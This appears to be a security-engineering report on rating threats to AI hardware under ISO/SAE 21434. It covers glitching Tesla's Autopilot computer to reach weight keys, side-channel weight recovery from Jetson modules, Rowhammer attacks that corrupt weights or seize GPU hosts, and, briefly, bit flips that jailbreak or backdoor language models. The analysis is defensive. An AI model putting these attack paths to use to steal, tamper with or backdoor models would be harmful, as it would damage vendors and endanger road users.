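Attack feasibility covers the effort an attack takes, and the example scales have no separate factor for whether the car would detect it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) proposes adding one. In its simulation of a lane-keeping system, an attacker on the car's internal network falsifies the reading of the car's position in the lane, using recordings of normal network traffic to keep the false readings plausible. The car drifted 1.25 metres from its intended course, more than the lane's half-width of 0.9 metres. The monitors, set to raise false alarms on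 1 per cent of normal readings, flagged at most 2.4 per cent of readings during the attack.

This attack scores 8 points, which makes it highly feasible, and ud din and Ahmed rate its impact as severe. The risk value is therefore 5. A version that relies on the manufacturer's confidential design data does about the same harm but scores 21 points, so its feasibility is low and its risk value 3. Four cruder attacks also get a risk value of 5, even though at least one monitor flagged between 66 and 100 per cent of the readings during each of them. The standard's example formula, R = 1 + I · F, can't separate them from the stealthy attack, because it contains only impact (I) and feasibility (F). ud din and Ahmed add a third term:

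R = 1 + I · F · E

E is the share of readings that the best monitor fails to flag. When impact (I) is severe and feasibility (F) is high, I · F is 4.

| Attack on the position reading | Usual risk value | E | Risk value with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false readings | 5 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| Reading frozen at one value | 5 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| Old readings replayed | 5 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| Random readings | 5 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
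| Readings blocked | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The formula separates the attacks, but it treats detection as if it prevented harm. When the attacker blocked the readings, a monitor detected it immediately, but the simulated car still left its lane for about a second. The attack's risk value still falls to 1.00, the lowest possible. That value would be justified only if the alarm triggered a response that kept the car safe, and ud din and Ahmed's formula doesn't include one. The share of flagged readings is also an awkward measure, since one early alarm might be enough for a safe response.

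The numbers come from a simulation of a 380-kilogram vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, averaged over three runs. The formula isn't part of the standard, and a team that adopted it would have to decide which step of an attack the monitors can observe. Monitors in a vehicle can't detect someone extracting a secret from a donor gateway in a laboratory, so E is 1 for that step. Detection can reduce the risk only later, when the attacker uses the secret on a vehicle.

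## Breaking into the computer that runs Tesla's driving model

Researchers in Berlin have carried out the kind of attack described in the hypothetical gateway example on a real car computer that runs an AI model. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers, brakes and keeps the car in its lane. It runs on a computer in the car that uses neural networks to process camera images. Tesla wants to keep the weights of those networks from its competitors. ISO/SAE 21434 covers this computer, unlike the accelerators in a data centre, because it is part of a series-production vehicle.

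Three doctoral students at Technische Universität (TU) Berlin, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, presented the attack on 27 December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers.

### From a scrap dealer to full control

The students analyzed a donor unit, a circuit board they bought from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Their tools cost about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, a repost of a Stern magazine article that relies on an interview in Der Spiegel.

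The board was a Hardware 3, the version of the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2019. Its main chip, designed by Tesla, includes accelerators for neural networks. A security processor on the chip checks the signature of all software before the chip runs it. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes how the students briefly cut this processor's supply voltage during a check, which made it accept an altered operating system that let them log in. They needed several months to get the electronics right. Keysight thinks that much of this time was unnecessary and that any professional laboratory could repeat the attack with commercial equipment. Keysight sells such equipment, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the method is one of the simplest forms of fault injection.

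According to the abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the students could extract program code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including one unique to each computer that identifies it to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a video that the car had recorded of its previous driver and then deleted without overwriting. They found a hidden "Executive Mode", which lets the car drive without the driver's hands on the wheel.

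### Whether they copied the model

The abstract mentions Tesla's machine-learning models only as something the hardware protects from competitors, and it doesn't claim that the students extracted any. Keysight reports that the students obtained some of Tesla's intellectual property but that encryption prevented them from accessing part of the data.

The best evidence comes from *Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues about Hardware 4, the version Tesla introduced in 2023. According to their slides, the computer downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla and separately receives the key that decrypts them. A processor on the chip decrypts this key, encrypts it again with a key specific to that chip, and stores it. When the car needs the model, the chip decrypts the weights inside the accelerator's protected memory area, and the decrypted weights never leave that area.

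While the processor unwraps the weight key, it holds the key in ordinary memory, where an attacker who controls the boot process can read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight key among the things an attacker can extract. They consider the chip's own root key safe because the hardware keeps it in a slot that software can use but not read.

The team does not report in its slides that it decrypted the weights or copied them out. The public evidence therefore shows that the driving model became reachable, but not that anyone took it. Taking it looks like a small further step, though. Someone with the weight key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the model on any computer, regardless of the protected memory in the car. Kühnapfel and colleagues conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights".

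### The earlier Nvidia chip

Before Tesla designed its own chips, Autopilot ran on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip that combines ordinary processors with a GPU. Another group at TU Berlin had already broken the chip's boot process, using a developer kit rather than a car (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021, *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*). They found a hidden program that Nvidia uses to test chips in the factory and disables before selling them. They re-enabled it with a voltage fault and used it to run their own code with the highest privileges. This gave them the chip's fixed boot program and the keys that decrypt later stages of the boot process.

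A fault lasts only until the next restart, but Bittner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make its effect permanent by hiding a small circuit in the device that repeats the fault each time it starts. In a self-driving car, the attacker could then change how the car reacts to people in its way. This is a different threat scenario from model theft because the attacker needs access to the victim's car.

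Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed that fault injection works on the Tegra X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, and it suggested ways to make the attack less effective on the vulnerable ones. The students also told Tesla about their findings on Hardware 3, according to Aussiedlerbote. Tesla had not responded publicly when Halfacree reported on the talk in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new defences against the attack in Hardware 4, but Tesla released Hardware 4 before the students' first talk, so its design doesn't show how the company reacted to their work.

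Another weakness in the Tegra X2 became public in December 2025. Katze (2025), in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, started with a headset that became almost useless when its manufacturer switched off the activation servers. She used fault injection to read the boot program from a developer kit and found a flaw in its USB recovery mode. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including the one in Tesla's Autopilot hardware, where she also demonstrated it. Nvidia can't fix it with an update. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes a similar flaw in the Tegra X1's recovery mode, which Nvidia could fix only in newly made chips.

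Katze needed fault injection only to find the flaw. Anyone repeating her attack needs a USB connection and suitable software, so the equipment rating drops from specialised to standard. In Breier and Hou's terms, the USB attack dominates the voltage attack on this chip, and no update can remove it from cars already on the road. A team assessing those cars can therefore ignore the voltage attack, but if it had done so in 2016 because physical attacks are hard, it would have overlooked the method later used to find the easier one.

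### Rating the theft of the model

Suppose the item in a TARA of the Hardware 4 computer is the computer with its software and its connection to Tesla. The asset is the model weights, and the property to protect is their confidentiality. The threat scenario is that an attacker reads the weights, and the attack path begins with a used board.

Rating feasibility by attack vector gives "very low", because the attack is physical, with the board on a bench. The attack-potential approach gives the following result for the break-in. The ratings are illustrative, based on the published accounts, and include no points for secrecy, as in Breier and Hou's method.

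| Factor | First attacker | Follower with a donor unit |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Sum and feasibility | 27, very low | 8, high |

If Keysight is right that a laboratory could have developed the attack within a month, the first attacker's sum falls to 14 and the feasibility rises to medium. The follower's feasibility would stay high even if the follower also had to be an expert, because the sum would be 11. Kühnapfel and colleagues measured how often their attack on Hardware 4 works once the equipment is ready. On the one chip they tested, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The equipment made about 33 attempts a second,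 so the attack succeeded every six seconds on average.

The 8 points cover only the break-in. A thief also has to capture the weight key, decrypt the file and work out its format, and the slides don't give a complete procedure for this. If an expert needed up to a month for these steps, the complete path would score 14 points and have medium feasibility. If somebody then published the missing steps, the complete path would score 8 points.

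The students told Der Spiegel that drivers needn't worry, because an attacker would have to remove the computer and reinstall it along with the equipment. Not Tesla App's *Security Risks Exposed after Berlin Researchers Uncover 'Elon Mode' in Teslas* reports that the students called the attack impractical outside a laboratory. That is a fair description of an attack on someone else's car, where the window of opportunity is rated difficult and the follower's sum rises to 18. It doesn't apply to stealing the model, because the thief never has to return the board to a car.

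### Harm that the impact scale leaves out

An analyst who rates the feasibility correctly may still arrive at the lowest possible risk value. The standard's four impact categories cover only harm to road users. When a competitor copies Tesla's weights, no driver is hurt, loses money, finds the car less usable or has private information exposed. Tesla loses money but isn't a road user, so the impact is negligible in all four categories. The example matrix assigns a negligible impact a risk value of 1 at every level of feasibility.

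The same break-in also exposes other assets, and comparing them shows how much the ratings depend on who suffers the harm. The impact ratings in this table are again illustrative, and the last column uses the follower's 8 points for every row.

| Damage scenario | Who is harmed | Impact | Risk by attack vector | Risk by attack potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies the model | Tesla | Negligible | 1 | 1 |
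| A buyer of the used board watches the previous driver's videos | The previous driver | Major | 1 | 4 |
| An owner unlocks the hidden hands-free mode | Other people on the road | Severe | 2 | 5 |
| A competitor copies the model, rated in a category for business harm | Tesla | Major | 1 | 4 |

A team that used attack potential would treat the break-in because of the videos and the driving mode, and some of those treatments would also protect the model. A stronger check at start-up, for example, would help protect all three assets. But the team could instead have the computer erase the videos properly and remove the driving mode from the software in customers' cars. Those changes would make both risks low but leave the model as exposed as before.

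To remedy this, the standard allows the manufacturer to add a category of its own, as in the fourth row. The manufacturer has to define the category's levels. For instance, it might rate a theft as moderate if it saves a competitor a few months of development and as major if it saves more than a year. It is sensible to report this rating separately from those for road users, so that a regulator can see which risks concern the public and which concern the company's profits. UN Regulation 155 gives manufacturers another reason to add such a category. Its Annex 5 lists the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle as product piracy, so a manufacturer has to consider the threat even if it is negligible on the standard's own scale.

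### One copy for the whole fleet

Hardware 4 encrypts the stored weight key with a key that is different in every car, as are the message keys in Breier and Hou's gateway. The keys can differ because no two cars need the same one, but all cars with the same computer and software release probably run the same weights. If they do, a thief needs to extract the weights from only one car.

A thief can choose which board to attack, so the model is only as secure as the most vulnerable one. Tesla can send new weights to its cars, but a competitor may be able to learn from the old ones for years.

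The theft can also lead to harm on the road, which brings it back within the standard's scope. Kühnapfel and colleagues mention that outsiders with access to the system could study adversarial attacks. In such an attack, someone prepares an input that looks harmless to a person but that the model misreads, such as a road sign with a pattern stuck to it. An attacker without the weights has to guess at patterns and watch how a car responds. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each change to the image shifts the model's output, adjust the pattern step by step, and test it thousands of times on their own computer without anyone noticing. They don't need to go near a road until the pattern is ready, and it could then mislead any car that runs the same model.

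In a TARA, this belongs in a separate threat scenario, in which the car's perception of the road loses its integrity. The theft is the first step of the attack path, and the impact is severe because the car could hit someone. Developing a pattern might take multiple experts (8 points) up to six months (17), with easy access to a public road (1) and specialised equipment (4). These illustrative ratings add up to 30, so feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2. But once somebody publishes a working pattern, a layman can print it and stick it on a sign within a day. That attack scores 1 point, for access to the road, and its risk value is 5.

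Breier and Hou's rule of rating attacks for a follower would suggest using the 5 from the start. The rule is reasonable for a voltage attack on a chip, because researchers have published many such attacks and the equipment is on sale. It is harder to justify here, because the pattern would have to work in changing light and from a moving car, and a follower can't copy an attack that nobody has developed. Tesla could also retrain the model after a pattern appeared, but it can't change the silicon in a flawed chip. A team could record the 2 with the assumption behind it, and reassess the scenario if someone publishes the weights or a working pattern.

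### Reading weights from a chip's radiation

The attacks on Autopilot exploit weaknesses in how the computer starts or handles keys, which a manufacturer can in principle correct in its next chip. But a chip also has to calculate with the weights, and that calculation gives off faint electromagnetic signals. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used these signals to recover weights from two Nvidia Jetson modules, which are small computers with GPUs for cameras, drones and vehicles. Earlier side-channel attacks had recovered weights from other kinds of chip, but on GPUs they had revealed only the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers).

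A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A GPU can't do this for a whole layer in one operation, so it builds up the total through partial sums:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is an input that the attacker knows, w_j is the weight they want, and s_(j−1) is the partial sum from the previous step. A 16-bit weight has about 35,000 plausible values. For each value, the attacker calculates the new partial sum and the strength of the signal it should produce. They compare these predictions with millions of recorded signals from known inputs, and the value whose predictions fit best is the weight. They then use it to calculate the partial sum needed to find the next weight.

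The attacker needs the module, a second module of the same type for practice, the model's architecture, and an oscilloscope with a small probe. Recording the signals took ten days on the older module, the Jetson Nano, and one day on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks on such chips, says the ten-day attack used about 15 million recordings. Aligning the recordings took another day or two. When the Orin Nano processed 16 inputs at once, the attack still worked, but recording and alignment together took five days.

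After that, each weight takes five or six minutes of computing. Horvath and colleagues recovered individual weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition network, which they had filled with random weights for the test. They did not recover the complete model. The smallest version of EfficientNet has about 5.3 million weights, so at six minutes each, a single computer would need about 60 years to recover them all. Because the work can be divided among many computers, Horvath and colleagues think that well-resourced attackers could manage a model of moderate size. A thousand computers would need about three weeks for the smallest EfficientNet and more than eleven years for a model with a billion weights.

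These estimates assume that the attack works equally well throughout the network. To recover a deeper layer's weights, the attacker has to know that layer's inputs, which requires recovering the earlier layers correctly. An error in an early layer could therefore make the weights recovered for all later layers wrong.

The attack-potential table handles this badly. Suppose a follower is an expert (6 points) with specialised equipment (4), unlimited access and public knowledge. If they have a thousand computers and finish within a month, they get 4 points for time and 14 in total, which is medium feasibility. If they have one computer, they get 19 points for time and 29 in total, which is very low feasibility. Most of the difference is the price of renting computers, which the table doesn't count unless the analyst treats the computers as equipment.

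Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. In out-of-context development, this would be an assumption that each customer has to check. A data centre operator can lock the building, but a carmaker sells the computer with the car and can't keep the owner, or the scrap dealer who later buys the wreck, away from it.

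A side channel is unlikely to be the easiest way to get the weights from Tesla's computer today. An attacker who can read the weight key doesn't need to measure anything, and Horvath and colleagues tested Nvidia's GPUs, not Tesla's accelerator. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend handling keys in hardware slots wherever possible. If Tesla did this for the weight key, attackers could no longer read it. The team would then have to assess what the accelerator radiates while it calculates with the decrypted weights, because neither encryption nor protected memory prevents these emissions.

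## Flipping bits in model weights on a shared GPU

Someone who rents time on a GPU in a data centre can disturb its memory by running an ordinary program, without the physical access that researchers had when they attacked Tesla's computer and Nvidia's Jetson modules. This technique, called Rowhammer, can change the weights of another customer's model. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers used it to ruin the accuracy of AI models, take control of the server hosting the GPU, and defeat the protection that Nvidia had recommended. They attacked the same type of card throughout, so a risk rating from early 2025 went out of date even though the product had not changed.

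### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. To read a cell, the chip opens the whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows next to it. The chip refreshes every cell many times a second, so in normal use the loss doesn't matter. But a program that opens the same rows thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell so far that its bit flips. Later refreshes preserve the wrong value until a program overwrites it.

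An operating system prevents one program from writing to another's memory. Rowhammer gets around this because the attacker accesses only their own memory, while the bits flip in neighbouring rows. Researchers have studied the effect on ordinary processors for over a decade, and newer memory is easier to attack. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that flipping a bit took 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Memory makers responded with chips that detect rows opened unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers now open many decoy rows as well, so that the chip loses track of the rows causing the flips.

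Error-correcting code (ECC) is an older protection, designed for accidental faults. The memory stores check bits with the data, in this case 8 for every 16 bytes. If one bit in those 16 bytes flips, ECC corrects it. If two flip, ECC detects the error but can't correct it. If three flip, ECC can treat the pattern as a single flip, change the wrong bit and report the data as correct.

ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory on these GPUs and slows some programs by up to 10 per cent, so not everyone uses it. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers leave it off by default on the GPUs they rent out.

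### What one bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign (s), five for an exponent (e) and ten for a fraction (m). The value of the weight is

w = (−1)^s · 2^(e−15) · (1 + m/1024)

In FP16, a weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead makes the weight about 0.5005, a change too small to notice.

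Most weights in a neural network are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such weight dominates the network's sums, and later layers then compute with meaningless values. Other number formats limit the damage. With 8-bit integers, for example, no single flip can change a weight by more than half its range.

The attacker can flip only memory cells that are weak enough. They can search for weak cells in memory they have rented, and then try to get the victim's data placed there.

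### From eight flips to control of the server

The GPUHammer team at the University of Toronto was the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. The team used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory that cloud providers also offer. With ECC off, they hammered four sections of the memory, called banks, and found eight flips. That was enough to hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and a single flip reduced the accuracy of five well-known image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent. The researchers compared the effect to "catastrophic brain damage" in the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

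The attack needs no special privileges, but the attacker and the victim must have data in the same memory bank. This can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one GPU. Nvidia published a security notice on 9 July 2025, according to a report in The Register that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. It urged customers to enable ECC (The Hacker News (2025)), which would have corrected all eight flips.

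Three papers at a security conference in May 2026 went further. GPUBreach, from Toronto, attacks the page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory. Flipping a bit in the right entry lets the attacker's program rewrite its own table and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues copied secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights this way. They also took control of the host server by corrupting data that Nvidia's driver trusts. This worked even though the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach, was on.

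The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the host only with the IOMMU off. However, Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that GDDRHammer produced far more flips and also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060. Sims wrote that ECC could only slow such attacks down, but the Toronto researchers consider it an adequate defence against all four attacks.

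That ended with *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which the Toronto group published on 25 August 2026 and will present at a conference in November. The new technique opens the rows next to the target 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, the group counted between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card. Adding the technique to the published GPUBreach code cut the time needed to break into the A6000's host from 21.9 hours to about a minute.

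The GPUThor researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable it. On the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it miscorrected without raising an alarm. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates this result by reporting that they defeated ECC on all four cards.

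Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The attack caused about one an hour, which could keep a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Within 18 hours the card met Nvidia's criteria for a defective product, so a dishonest customer could use the attack to claim a free replacement.

The single undetected error was enough to take full control of the host with the IOMMU on. The detected errors can also give full control, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after each one, but only if the IOMMU is off. Finding a suitable error without setting off the alarm takes about four days, and the attack itself then takes less than two minutes. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this on a card with a single user, where they could predict the memory layout. They have not shown it on a card that several customers use at once, where the layout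 may be harder to predict.

### Which GPUs are affected

GPUThor worked on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all of which belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. It produced no bit flips on several other cards, including the newer L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

The largest AI models run mainly on data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100, which use stacked memory called HBM. Nobody has published a Rowhammer flip on any of these accelerators. Lin and colleagues tested one accelerator with HBM2, the A30, and found no flips. Nvidia also says it knows of none on the HBM2e devices tested, according to CyberInsider (2026).

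This is weak evidence that HBM is safe. Researchers with laboratory equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips by opening a row about 20,000 times, and the GPUHammer team achieved close to 500,000 row openings per refresh period on the A6000. The test on the A30 covered one gigabyte and used a technique developed for a different type of memory. Lin and colleagues think the unaffected cards may have better countermeasures, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome.

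The Next Web also mentions a report that an attacker could still take over a server through an A100. According to the GPUThor paper, the A100 can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, but its ECC is no stronger, so three flips in the same 16 bytes could still go unnoticed if an attacker managed to produce them.

Nvidia updated its advice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research, summarises the notice for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient. It advises customers to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

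### Rating the same threat at each date

Suppose a cloud provider analyses a server with A6000 cards that several customers share. The asset is a customer's model weights while they are in GPU memory, and the property to protect is their integrity. The threat scenario is that another customer changes the weights. Assume the provider has added an impact category for business harm, as Tesla would have to, and rates the impact as major.

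The ratings below are illustrative. The attacker rents access to the GPU and uses a normal computer, so window of opportunity and equipment add almost nothing to the sum.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower with published code |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
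| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 24, low | 5, high |

With a major impact, the risk value is 2 for the first attacker and 4 for the follower. The follower's value is higher only because someone else published the attack. Before GPUThor, an attacker would have had to invent a new technique to flip bits with ECC on. If that takes multiple experts (8 points) more than six months (19), the total with easy access is 28, so feasibility is very low and the risk value is 1.

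| Date | What is public | Risk with ECC off | Risk with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | No attack on this kind of GPU | 2 | 1 |
| August 2025 | GPUHammer, with code due that month | 4 | 1 |
| May 2026 | GPUBreach, with code | 4 | 1 |
| August 2026 | GPUThor, without code | 4 | 2 |
| 15 November 2026 | GPUThor, if the code appears as planned | 4 | 4 |

The risk value of 2 for August 2026 is based on the assumption that an expert needs up to six months to rebuild GPUThor from the paper, which gives a sum of 24. If the expert needed only a month, the sum would be 11 and the risk value would already be 4 in August. A month is plausible because the paper explains the technique and the code for the earlier attacks is available. The risk value of 4 for November is based on the assumption that GPUThor also works with ECC on when several customers share the card. A provider that doesn't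 want to rely on the attack failing under those conditions should use the 4 now.

GPUBreach doesn't change the risk value for this threat, but it requires another damage scenario because an attacker who controls the host can harm every customer on the server. If the provider rates this impact as severe, the risk value for that scenario is 5 with ECC off.

Breier and Hou's rule of rating hardware attacks for a follower would have given the unprotected card a 4 from the start. The rule would have been right in this case, because it was reasonable to expect someone to make Rowhammer work on GPUs. The attack had worked on other computers for a decade, and GPU memory uses the same kind of cell.

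The attack-vector approach would not have reflected the change. An analyst could classify the attack as a network attack, because the attacker rents the GPU over the internet, or as a local one, because the program runs on the server. The risk value is 4 for a network attack and 2 for a local one, whatever researchers publish.

### A treatment that expired

A provider that followed Nvidia's advice in July 2025 would have enabled ECC and recorded that this reduced the risk from 4 to 1. The lower rating depended on attackers being unable to flip two or more bits in the same 16 bytes. Thirteen months later that was no longer true, but ECC was still on, so an auditor who checked the setting would have found nothing wrong.

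The provider may never have written this assumption down. Cybersecurity claims cover risks that a company shares or retains, so a company that reduces a risk has less reason to record why it believes the control works.

The assumption was also one that the provider could have put a number on. If n flips fall at random in a gigabyte of memory, which contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

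D = n² / (2 · 67,000,000)

Because n is squared, ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many pairs. Lin and colleagues collected the flip counts in this table for the A6000 with ECC off, and the estimates follow from the formula.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Estimated pairs per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GeForge | 18 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 0.00002 |
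| GDDRHammer | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 98 |

The estimate fits the measurements well. Lin and colleagues hammered half a gigabyte of the A6000's memory and found 53 pairs, where the formula predicts 49. In a quarter of a gigabyte of memory on the A5000, they found 306, where the formula predicts about 266.

In July 2025, ECC had a very large safety margin. By May 2026, GDDRHammer had shown that most of it was gone. Its rate of 0.004 pairs per gigabyte gives about a one-in-five chance of a pair somewhere on a 48-gigabyte card. A provider that had recorded flips per gigabyte as the basis for its rating would have had reason to reopen that rating three months before GPUThor.

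A provider should therefore reopen a rating when a stronger attack on the same type of memory is published, even if the attack doesn't yet defeat the control. It should do the same when working code is released, because later attackers can reuse the code instead of developing the attack themselves. The GPUThor code is due on 15 November 2026, so a provider can schedule that review now. A new notice from the manufacturer is another good reason to reopen a rating, as is a change in how the provider uses the cards. For example, if it starts to share GPUs that used to have one customer each, the old window-of-opportunity rating no longer applies.

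None of these triggers would have helped between April and August 2026. Lin and colleagues told Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon about GPUThor on 29 April, and Nvidia asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. Smaller providers' ratings were already wrong, and they had no way to find out. A fixed review date doesn't solve this, but a provider can at least avoid assuming that no attack exists because none has been published.

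Monitoring can also reveal an attack under way. A sudden rise in corrected errors is suspicious, and so is a card that keeps replacing faulty rows with spare ones. But the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable once it reaches a few thousand, and the card replaces a row only after ECC detects an error it can't correct. The most dangerous errors are those that ECC "corrects" wrongly, and they look like ordinary corrected errors.

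### Tampering without a measure of behaviour

STRIDE correctly classifies a flipped bit in a weight as tampering. This helps analysts who have thought only about theft remember that someone might alter the weights, but the label is the same whether 0.5 becomes 0.5005 or 32,768. Some changes to an ordinary file also matter more than others, but an engineer can usually look at the altered part and say what it does, which nobody can do by looking at a changed weight alone.

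How the model's behaviour changes matters as well as how much it changes. GPUHammer made models useless, which a customer would probably notice quickly. Other researchers have used bit flips to jailbreak language models, so that they answer requests they should refuse, or to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular signal appears in its input. A model altered in either way can still do well on ordinary tasks. When feasibility is high, the example matrix gives a risk value of 1 for a negligible impact and 5 for a severe one, and flips in the same weights file could justify either.

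The analyst therefore has to describe the changed behaviour in the damage scenario and find a way to measure it. To detect lost accuracy, the provider can periodically run a fixed set of test questions on the model in GPU memory, not on a fresh copy from the disk. Adding requests that the model should refuse would help detect a jailbreak. Such tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know which signal sets it off.

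### Checking the weights in memory

Comparing the weights with their original values can reveal an alteration regardless of its effect on the model's behavior. The simplest method is a program that regularly calculates a checksum of the weights in GPU memory and compares it with the correct one. Weights don't change while a model is answering requests, so any difference means something is wrong. However, the model may give bad answers until the next check, and an attacker who controls the host can disable the program. Attestation, a signed statement of the software a device is running, doesn't detect the flipped bits if the device measures its software only at start-up, before the bits flip.

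The accelerator itself could check the weights each time it reads them. It would store a message authentication code, which is a checksum that depends on a secret key, with each block of data. ECC fails when too many bits flip at once, but a message authentication code detects practically any change, regardless of how many bits flip. The code can't repair the data, so the operator would have to reload the model, and an attacker could still interrupt the service by flipping bits.

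The main obstacle is the extra memory and memory traffic that the codes require. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data increases memory traffic by 12.5 per cent, according to *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The codes for 48 gigabytes of data would take up another 6 gigabytes. The paper's design for an AI accelerator, also called SeDA, combines the codes for all the blocks in a layer of the network into one. These layer codes are few enough to fit on the accelerator chip itself, where Rowhammer can't reach them and reading them causes no memory traffic. Each block's code also depends on the block's position, so that an attacker can't swap two blocks without changing the combined code.

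In simulations, SeDA reduced the performance overhead by about 12 per cent on both a server accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and a much smaller one modelled on a phone chip. Xuan and colleagues did not test it on a GPU, where many unrelated programs use the memory in less predictable ways. With a layer code, the accelerator also has to hold back the model's answer until the check is complete, because it can confirm that a layer is intact only after reading all of it.

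Checking the weights alone would not have stopped GPUBreach. In one experiment, Lin, Yan and colleagues altered a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematical library while it was in GPU memory, leaving the weights untouched. The accuracy of models using the library fell from as much as 80 per cent to 0, but every checksum of the weights would still have been correct. To prevent this, the accelerator would also have to check program code and page tables, which change more often than weights and are not part of any layer of the network.

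Providers can't add such checks to the cards they already own, but they can stop sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other, although this leaves expensive hardware idle part of the time. It protects one customer's weights from another's program on the same GPU, but it doesn't protect the host, because GPUThor needs only one user who is allowed to run a program on the card.

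## Management firmware and attestation in an AI server

Even when each customer has their own card, whoever controls the server can usually read the weights as they pass through it. An attacker can gain that control without exploiting a flaw in the operating system, because an AI server also contains several smaller computers whose firmware runs beneath the operating system.

An AI server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer used to manage the server remotely. In June 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used BMC firmware. In October 2025, researchers published a cheap way to forge attestations, a server's signed statements of what it is running. Chip makers replied that the forgery requires physical access to the server, and that their products don't defend against attackers who have it.

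### The firmware in an AI server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and network connection. Operators use it to restart and update the server, monitor temperatures, view the server's screen remotely and change its start-up settings. Nvidia's DGX H100 AI servers rely on one, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. Many server makers adapt MegaRAC, from American Megatrends (AMI), instead of writing their own BMC firmware.

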